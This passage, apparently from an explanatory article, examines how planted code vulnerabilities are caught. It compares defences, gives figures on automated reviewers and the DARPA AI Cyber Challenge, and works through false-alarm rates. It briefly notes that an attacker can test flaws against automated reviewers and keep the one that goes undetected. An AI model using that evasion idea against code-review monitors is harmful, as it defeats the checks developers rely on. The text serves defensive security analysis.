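| Static analysis of the finished code | Too late | Weak, unless a rule covers who owns each invoice |
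| Security test with two accounts | Too late | Catches the flaw |
| Access rule in the database | Little effect | Refuses the request even if the page is wrong |

A simple test catches the second flaw. It logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and expects a refusal. But whoever writes the test must base it on the company's rule about who may see an invoice. If a model derives the test from the faulty code, it may write one that the code passes.

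### Inspecting every change

The optimistic view is that machines can examine every change, which people never did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests by April 2026. If only those reviews catch planted vulnerabilities, as in the earlier example, and they catch half of the ones in the pull requests they cover, people would find about 10.5% of the total. An automated reviewer that reads every change would find more even if it detected just 11%.

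Some automated systems do far better than that under favourable conditions. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws created for the contest (86%). According to Ghanem, they also produced accepted repairs for 68% of the flaws they found and discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code. The average cost was about $152 per task. The detection rate for flaws planted by a real attacker would probably be lower than 86%, because the attacker could test flaws against similar tools and keep only one that the tools miss.

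An automated reviewer that checks every change can also raise many false alarms. If ten of 1,000 changes contain a flaw, a reviewer that catches 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of clean changes will raise about 56 alarms, six of them real. When nearly nine out of ten alarms are false, developers may start to dismiss them, as they do permission prompts. A second automated check can remove some false alarms, but it may also remove real ones.

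When someone discovers a planted vulnerability, a developer can also write a rule to search all the company's code for it, including changes that people approved years earlier. This should work well for a payload that always uses the same unsafe setting. Missing ownership checks look different in every program, so finding the others would take a separate test for each one.
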